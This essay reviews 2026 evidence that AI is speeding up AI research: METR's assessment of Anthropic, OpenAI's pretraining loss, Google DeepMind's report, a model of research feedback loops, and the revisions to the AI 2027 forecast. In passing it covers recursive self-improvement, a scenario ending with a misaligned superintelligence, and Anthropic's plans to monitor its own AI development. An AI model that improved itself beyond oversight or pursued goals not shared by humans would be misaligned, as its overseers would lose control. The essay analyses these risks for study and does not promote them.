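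METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already using more compute every year before October 2025, which helps explain why its models improve but not why they began to improve faster. METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Researchers at Anthropic still use AI mainly as an assistant. It cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described early signs that it soon might.

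Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of a report of about 100 pages. For this version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, but accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check.

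One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during or before the work and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's contribution. METR has also contradicted the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the company's public report in August understated the acceleration. These are reasons to take METR's judgement seriously, but the 80% is still a guess based largely on unpublished evidence.

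### What the 80% implies

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 1.9. Assuming the causes of the increase simply add together, AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, and everything else supplies 0.18. Without the additional help from AI, Anthropic would move at 1.18 times its old pace, so AI is speeding it up by a factor of 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6.

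| Pace compared with before | Pace without the extra help from AI | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 2.1 |

If the causes multiply instead, the speed-up in the third row is 1.9^0.8, or 1.7, so the assumption makes little difference there. The choice of benchmark data matters more. Both versions measure AI's help against a period in which Anthropic's programmers already used AI, so the speed-up compared with having no AI would be larger.

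Staff gave much higher figures in informal polls. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because respondents gave them little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

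Claims about how much AI raises productivity also need a clear meaning. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier figure of four times. Taken literally, the figure means that Anthropic would do just as well with no AI help if its technical staff could do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the figure was true in this sense. METR (2026) cites an eightfold rise in the lines of code that Anthropic's staff added with Mythos, but warns that code output is hard to convert into research productivity.

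In a survey at OpenAI, researchers said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. OpenAI reports median answers of 40% of their team's staff and, in a separate question, 30% of the team's computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is worth as much as a full team without agents, then the agents make each person worth about 1.7 people (1 / 0.6). This figure also rests on opinion, but the researchers had to weigh AI against something else they needed, and the result is far closer to METR's estimate than to the polls.

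### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers track its progress with the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

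OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of several models on a part of the company's own code that they had not trained on. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

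That ratio is large mostly because the earlier period was slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI made its gains in later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. According to gw, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research producing results at once. Ordinary human research could produce the same sudden drop if it was released late and combined with unused computing power.

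If the early progress was just delayed, the average over the whole period is a fairer baseline. The figure fell by 0.23, from 0.99 to 0.76, in about four years, or nearly 0.06 a year. The recent rate is between two and three times that average, rather than seven times. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

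The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. If the newer tokens contain more text, each is harder to predict, and the flat years would look flatter than they were. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, because some of any text is unpredictable.

General measures of ability also show no break as large as the one in the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a hypothesis from METR's research note of 5 December that might explain the difference. Models differ in how well they turn additional output, such as longer reasoning, into better answers, and the ECI includes this skill while the loss does not.

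### Google DeepMind's report

In October, Google DeepMind looked for an acceleration in AI progress and found none that was statistically significant. Its index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, according to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). The newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

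The report also drew on a survey of 12 senior staff. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, and the share of code changes that people handed over entirely to an agent had grown from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People were still central to choosing research directions and diagnosing failed training runs.

With only about six months of data, a real change could fail to reach statistical significance. A speed-up of 1.3 times is at the bottom of the range METR considers plausible for Anthropic, so the two companies' results are compatible. The results may also differ for a real reason, such as how much each company uses agents.

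Google's leaders have described AI's role more enthusiastically than the company's October report did. That month, its co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. AI may have become more useful there since the report. But "self-improvement" can mean anything from an engineer using a coding assistant to a model designing its successor, and the index is better evidence of the pace of progress than either remark.

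### When a feedback loop accelerates

A simple model from the economics of research shows what a self-sustaining acceleration would require. Let A be the quality of AI software, such as how much a fixed amount of computing can achieve, and let R be the effort that goes into research. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β).

The constant c only sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better.

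With human researchers, effort has to keep growing just to hold the pace steady. If AI does the research instead, and research effort, R, is proportional to the software level, A, the growth rate becomes a constant times A^(λ − β). As the software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays the same if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows examples in which the first doubling takes six months.

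| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 2.9 years |
| 0 | The same | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 10 years |

Small differences in the exponents therefore determine whether the result is an intelligence explosion or a gradual slowdown. Even in the bottom row, software improves a thousandfold without any more people, so the loop could have large effects even if it doesn't accelerate.

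Past growth rates give a rough idea of λ / β. For software to have improved at a steady rate, the growth in effort must have just made up for the growing difficulty, which means that

λ / β = log(yearly growth of A) / log(yearly growth of R).

As noted earlier, Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three to six times as efficient every year, while spending on computing grew threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If that spending is used as a measure of research effort, λ / β is between 0.8 (log 3 / log 4) and 1.6 (log 6 / log 3), a range that includes the threshold of 1. The measure is crude, because companies use much of their computing to serve customers, and counting researchers instead would give a different answer.

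The model's assumption about effort is not yet true, because people still direct the research at all three companies. Anthropic's current speed-up shows that AI is a useful tool, but not that λ exceeds β.

### Experiments and chips

The main argument against a runaway loop is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Suppose that 45% of the time a research project takes is human work and 55% is waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the human part 12 times as fast, the whole project becomes

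1 / (0.55 + 0.45 / 12) = 1.7

times as fast. Anthropic's staff could then be right about their own productivity and METR right about the company. Workers of unlimited speed would raise the figure only to 1.8.

The same limit changes the condition for acceleration. If effort depends equally on thinking and experiments, and only the thinking grows with A, then R grows in proportion to the square root of A. The loop then accelerates only if λ is more than twice β, and the rough range just calculated lies entirely below that threshold. Companies keep buying chips, but chips take years to make and install, so they add steady growth rather than a loop that runs at the speed of software.

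AI could loosen this limit by getting more from each experiment. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more trials, although the benefits of some ideas show up only in very large models. Choosing experiments more wisely would have the same effect. If experiments count for half of research effort, getting twice as much from each one would multiply total effort by 1.4.

AI models were still weak at such judgement in METR's November tests. People also disagree about what good judgement is. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's preferred choices only 77% of the time. Developers will find it hard to train a model on judgements that experts dispute.

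METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that a shortage of ideas, data or computing for training and experiments would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. But its opinion of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

### Causes other than AI

Anthropic may have gone through a change that OpenAI went through earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist breaks the ECI down by company. The acceleration of 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's and came with its reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI research assistants had caused this second speedup, it should have compounded the first, making the leading models improve about four times as fast as they originally did. Instead, each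 company sped up once, by a similar amount. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's speedup couldn't just be the result of adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI.

METR's finding on training compute only partly answers this question. A company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or learn to use it more effectively there, without increasing its total compute any faster. Such a shift would speed up progress only temporarily, which is why *METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown.

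Another possibility is that Anthropic started to build larger models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, reportedly belonged to a new tier above the Opus models, so its high score could be a jump that later models would not repeat. One strong model can easily distort a trend. Anthropic's own calculations from that time found that growth on its index became 1.86 times as fast if the break in the trend was placed at Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it was placed one model later, at Opus 4.6.

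The unreleased models weaken this explanation, because a single jump would not have made the trend after it steeper. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep as before. Anthropic's progress would then reflect both larger models and a real acceleration, though a smaller one than METR's figure of 1.9.

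The old pace may also have been unusually slow. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high, and the figure of 1.4 for all developers supports this. The problem is less serious than with OpenAI's loss, because Anthropic's earlier progress was steady and somewhat faster than OpenAI's had been before 2024.

None of these explanations excludes a contribution from AI, but together they make 80% look high. They also imply different paths for Anthropic's line. Reinforcement learning or larger models would leave it straight at its new slope, or let it flatten, whereas a feedback loop with λ above β would make it steeper with each generation. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of its report on uncutnews.ch. Anthropic's index is rising by about 29 points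 a year, so if the pace doubled again, the index would be some 15 points above its current trend after six months. That gap is larger than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, ran from 151.5 to 158.4. A second acceleration as large as the first should therefore be visible by the middle of 2027.

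## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a near-future scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast that relies on a feedback loop in AI research. Within nine months, the project postponed its predicted dates by several years, but by November 2026 it had moved them earlier again.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024. He had become known for a 2021 blog post about how AI would develop up to 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with predicting, more than a year before ChatGPT, models that reason in written steps, broad controls on chip exports and training runs that cost $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* mentions some misses. The rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years sooner than he expected. Scott Alexander, who writes that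 blog, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. The other three authors are Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean.

### The story

AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. Most of the story takes place at OpenBrain, a fictional company whose rivals are three to nine months behind.

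| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents go on sale but make silly mistakes, and few people use them |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres, for models that take up to 200 times as much computing to train as GPT-4 |
| 2026 | Agents take over more programming, and China's government starts to treat AI as urgent |
| Early 2027 | AI can do all of OpenBrain's coding, the US government draws AI companies closer, and China steals the leading model |
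| Mid-2027 | AI passes human level |
| End of 2027 or early 2028 | Superintelligence arrives |

The project divides the final year into four milestones. The first is a "superhuman coder", which can do as much as a company's whole programming staff could if every programmer were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. Next come a "superhuman AI researcher" and then a "superintelligent AI researcher", which surpasses the best human researcher by more than the best surpasses an average one. The last milestone is superintelligence in every field.

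The scenario has two endings. In one, companies and governments keep racing and build a superintelligence that does not share human goals. In the other, they slow down, and the outcome is more hopeful.

### Two calculations behind the dates

The project used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended METR's trend in time horizons to the task length that the forecasters thought such a coder would need, and allowed for AI speeding up research along the way. With their central values, this method gave January 2027 if time horizons grew superexponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially.

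The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", started with a forecast of when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, the set of machine learning problems that Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree about. It then added time for each thing that makes real programming jobs harder than those problems, such as larger codebases and the lack of quick feedback.

Most of the people involved in AI 2027 expected a superhuman coder to arrive later than it does in the scenario. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. Lifland's calculation gave December 2028, but he put his own median at 2030 because he suspected that the model had faults he had not found. FutureSearch, which worked on the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did, according to a copy of its article on the Longterm Wiki.

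### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the project replaced these calculations with the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI research at a leading company. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the simulation into three stages.

1. **Automating coding.** This stage ends with an Automated Coder, AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers. The model extends METR's trend to the horizon such an AI would need. It bends the trend down if computing power or staff grow more slowly, and up if AI speeds up research or if longer tasks become easier to master.
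2. **Automating research judgement.** The authors call this skill "research taste". It includes choosing a direction, picking experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher.
3. **Rapid self-improvement.** AI now does all the research, and the model calculates whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

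In the first stage, the date depends heavily on the horizon an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo said he did not know whether AI would have to succeed 80% of the time at one-month tasks or at 100-year tasks. His median guess for the required horizon was three years.

The third stage depends mostly on three numbers: how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than average ones, how fast AI's judgement improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. These determine whether improvements in judgement alone would make each doubling of AI's help to research come faster than the last. The *AI 2027* model assumed that each doubling would take about 30% less time than the one before, whereas in the new model's median case each takes 20% longer.

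If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take about ten months on the old assumption and six and a half years on the new one. The full model is faster than that because it also includes growth in computing power and further progress in coding. Its results are also very uncertain. Judgement alone produced ever-faster doublings in 38% of the simulations, and 17% of the simulations were at least as fast as the *AI 2027* model.

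The authors had data for only some of these numbers and guessed the rest.

### Why coding automation moved three to five years

With Lifland's central values, the new model forecast that the superhuman coder would arrive in December 2031. That was five years later than the old model's forecast with superexponential growth and a little over three years later than its forecast with exponential growth.

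- About two years came from a smaller speed-up before coding is fully automated. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, the pace would stay doubled, although improvements get harder to find. It had also overestimated how much half-finished automation would help, partly because of a programming error.
- About one year came from new estimates of the time-horizon trend.
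- Another year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff.
- The last year came from counting the computing that experiments need, which the old model had left out.

As the authors acknowledge, most of this shift came from finding mistakes. AI progress did not slow nearly enough during 2025 to explain a five-year change.

### Four updates in eleven months

| Update | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | What moved the dates |
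|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in 2030, Superhuman AI Researcher in 2031 | Automated Coder in mid-2032 | The rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and better coding agents |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 | Superhuman AI Researcher in about 2030 | Two new methods, which moved the dates only slightly |
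| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

In April the AI Futures Project cut its estimates of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo's cut brings the forecast date forward by 15 months for every ten doublings still to come. He also lowered the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was a judgement about what the milestone requires and did not follow from a measurement. It removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

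The two methods added in August start from revenue and from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If U is the uplift now, U* is the uplift at which coding counts as automated and D is the doubling time, the wait is

D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1)).

Kokotajlo guessed a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. With these values, the formula gives 21 months, or about May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.2, it would give 33 months and a date in 2029.

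Kokotajlo estimated the date of the Automated Coder from time horizons, uplift and revenue. He got nearly the same date each time, which made him somewhat more confident. But all three estimates used his own guesses, and the authors conceded that they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three teams had worked separately.

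### The November forecast

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This finding moved the forecast dates more than anything else in 2026. Lifland and colleagues responded within a week and tried several ways of using it to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The December model, keeping only simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |
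| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's help per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extending what staff say about their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

All but one of the dates fall in 2027, and several of the methods would give earlier dates if they included further acceleration. But the methods rely largely on Anthropic's recent rate of progress or on what its staff and managers report, so if Anthropic's figures are misleading, most of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

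The February date is also weak because it relies on a small fraction of the model's output. Fewer than 4% of the simulations on Kokotajlo's August settings had reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November, and the method discards the rest. When the authors also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because fewer of the very fast simulations fitted. The authors looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

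Their forecast of a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 also depends on skill at AI research turning quickly into skill at law, management and all other desk work. The December model represented that step only very roughly.

### How the scenario has held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the first nine months of the scenario with what had happened. For each numerical prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the predicted pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

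| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Central path of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times as fast |
| Largest training run | Continued growth | Probably nothing much larger than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 |
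| AI's speed-up of AI research | Already noticeable in early 2025 | Behind |

Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. The authors averaged within categories first; taking every prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In the time-horizon row, progress was on schedule compared with the model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the authors had originally published, which contained an error.

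By July the estimate had risen to about 75%, and in August the project put it at 70 to 90%, depending on the choice of measures. The largest numerical miss was public attention to AI, which had grown much less than AI 2027 predicted, at least in the survey the authors had chosen. AI 2027 also predicted that China would bring its AI companies together into one national effort by mid-2026, and nothing similar had happened. The scenario was more accurate about the gap between the leading American and Chinese models, which it put at six months and which was about four months by one index.

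The speed-up of AI research went from one of the lowest-scoring predictions to one of the highest. In February the authors gave it a low score mainly because they had lowered their estimate of where it started. A member of the AI Futures Project explained in a comment that *AI 2027* came out before a METR study in which AI slowed programmers down. The team had assumed too much help from AI in early 2025, and the actual speed-up only reached that level by the end of the year. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

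AI 2027 places the rise from automated coding to superintelligence between about January and December 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the rise would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, 32 to 49 months after publication. At 90%, superintelligence would arrive in the spring of 2028. In February the authors thought this simple calculation gave dates that were too early, because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly. They postponed the 65% dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

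### Did the curve decide the answer?

The most detailed criticism of the original calculations came in mid-2025 from a blogger who writes as titotal, who objected mainly to the superexponential curve. Such a curve reaches infinity on a definite date, so almost any assumption about the present or the target produces a forecast shortly before that date.

Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Twenty doublings then take 35 months. If a superhuman coder needs a horizon a million times longer than that, the twenty extra doublings add only about four months, compared with 80 under plain exponential growth. The choice of this curve therefore mostly determined the date, whatever METR's data showed. Other critics added that the model would persuade only people who already expected an intelligence explosion.

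The authors defend the curve's general shape by arguing that if AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its horizon has no limit, so the trend must steepen at some point. This argument is sound, but it gives no reason to think that the steepening starts before 2027 or that each doubling takes 10% less time. A better defence is that the old model gave a date of September 2028 even without the curve, though that version still had the errors the authors later corrected.

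The shape of the growth curve still affected the December model's results. On Kokotajlo's settings, assuming plain exponential growth delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, however, the delay was only to 2030, because a trend that fast reaches the target soon even if growth is only exponential. The uplift method added in August also depends less on the curve. titotal's objection was serious in 2025, but it is weaker against the November forecast, whose main weakness is its reliance on one company.

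### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, also from April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world about as fast as electricity or the internet did. New methods have to become products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Each step takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects to take decades. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect superhuman AI to have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution within ten years.

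Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) gives examples of slow adoption. OpenAI let people buy from Walmart inside ChatGPT, with disappointing results, and struggled to attract users to its web browser for agents. Observer estimates that even if AI stopped improving, businesses and other institutions would need more than ten years to absorb what already exists.

Slow adoption would not stop the feedback loop in *AI 2027*, because the loop runs inside an AI company. OpenBrain's researchers can use a new model the day it is ready, without waiting for customers, regulators or retrained staff. Slow adoption is a much stronger objection to the end of the story, in which superintelligence transforms the economy and the balance of power within months. It is also a reason not to read "can automate all white-collar work" as a forecast of mass unemployment in 2028.

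An AI company has its own bottleneck, the computing power that experiments need. Alexander, who wrote the scenario with Kokotajlo and colleagues, defended it against this objection. The team had asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. Alexander argued that these modest gains would build on one another and produce superintelligence in about a year. The December model gave more weight to the bottleneck, which was one of the changes that moved its dates later.

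Naam criticizes the forecast on different grounds, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google. Influential forecasts expect that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that would take a person years, but the data show that real work at these companies is messier and that AI handles far shorter tasks in it. He does not blame the forecasters, who lacked this data when they built their models, but he thinks they should use it now.

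### Reactions to METR's report

METR's report on Anthropic alarmed many people besides the AI Futures Project. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI, and has called for a pause until safety and security are much better. His alarm carries some weight because he used to be the best-known advocate of the view that AI would take off slowly.

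*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration in its own safety policy. The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, with automation of research as a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might reach the threshold imminently. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have made its models harder to steal by the time it crosses the threshold, and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. Cotra also wrote that extrapolating the acceleration would give superintelligence within a year, though she calls that calculation naive and wants far more and better evidence.

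Mother Jones describes Christiano's six-month warning as an outlier. It reports that even the people most worried about AI usually think extreme dangers are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. It adds that these people form a small world, and that Cotra and Christiano, for example, are married. When several people who know each other well react with alarm to the same report, their reactions are not independent evidence.

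Zvi Mowshowitz was less surprised than most. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz gives the Superhuman AI Researcher a little less than an even chance of arriving in 2027. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, provided that nobody slows development. He advises people to distrust both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if the crucial events come later (thezvi).

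Mowshowitz's forecast differs from the project's by less than the headlines suggest. The project thinks the milestone is likely in 2027 and he thinks it is slightly unlikely, so their probabilities could be as close as 60% and 45%.

### Revising in both directions

The project's updates show some signs that its forecasters are responding to new evidence. They also show signs that the forecasters had little evidence to begin with, which may be the case when a forecast changes by years every few months.

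In December 2025 Kokotajlo listed what would change his mind. He would move his dates earlier if horizons kept growing at the recent pace, or if AI companies' revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026. He would move them later if revenue grew twofold or less. He thought the benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow. They continued, Anthropic's revenue kept growing about tenfold a year, and in April 2026 he moved his dates earlier. An observer could have predicted the direction of that update from the data alone, which is good evidence that he was responding to events.

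He also wrote in December that he had private information and expected his next update to move his forecast earlier, so his published median was probably later than the date he really believed.

The size of the changes is harder to defend. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would automate coding by mid-2027. Eleven months later, he thought AI would probably take over all of AI research during 2027, a more advanced milestone. Large revisions were always possible because his December forecast was very broad, with a 10% chance that coding would still not be automated in 2085. But a forecast that broad is little help in predicting what will happen in any particular year, and the median that newspapers quote from it can jump by years when one input changes.

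Comparing actual progress with the original scenario has given much steadier forecasts. Between February and August 2026, the estimated pace of progress rose from 65% of the scenario's pace to between 70 and 90%, and the simple calculation continued to put superintelligence between spring 2028 and mid-2029. Meanwhile, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding alone moved from 2030 to 2028. The authors grade their own scenario, and choosing different measures would change the result. But they cannot alter what they published in April 2025, so it is a better reference point than a model whose settings they revise every few months.
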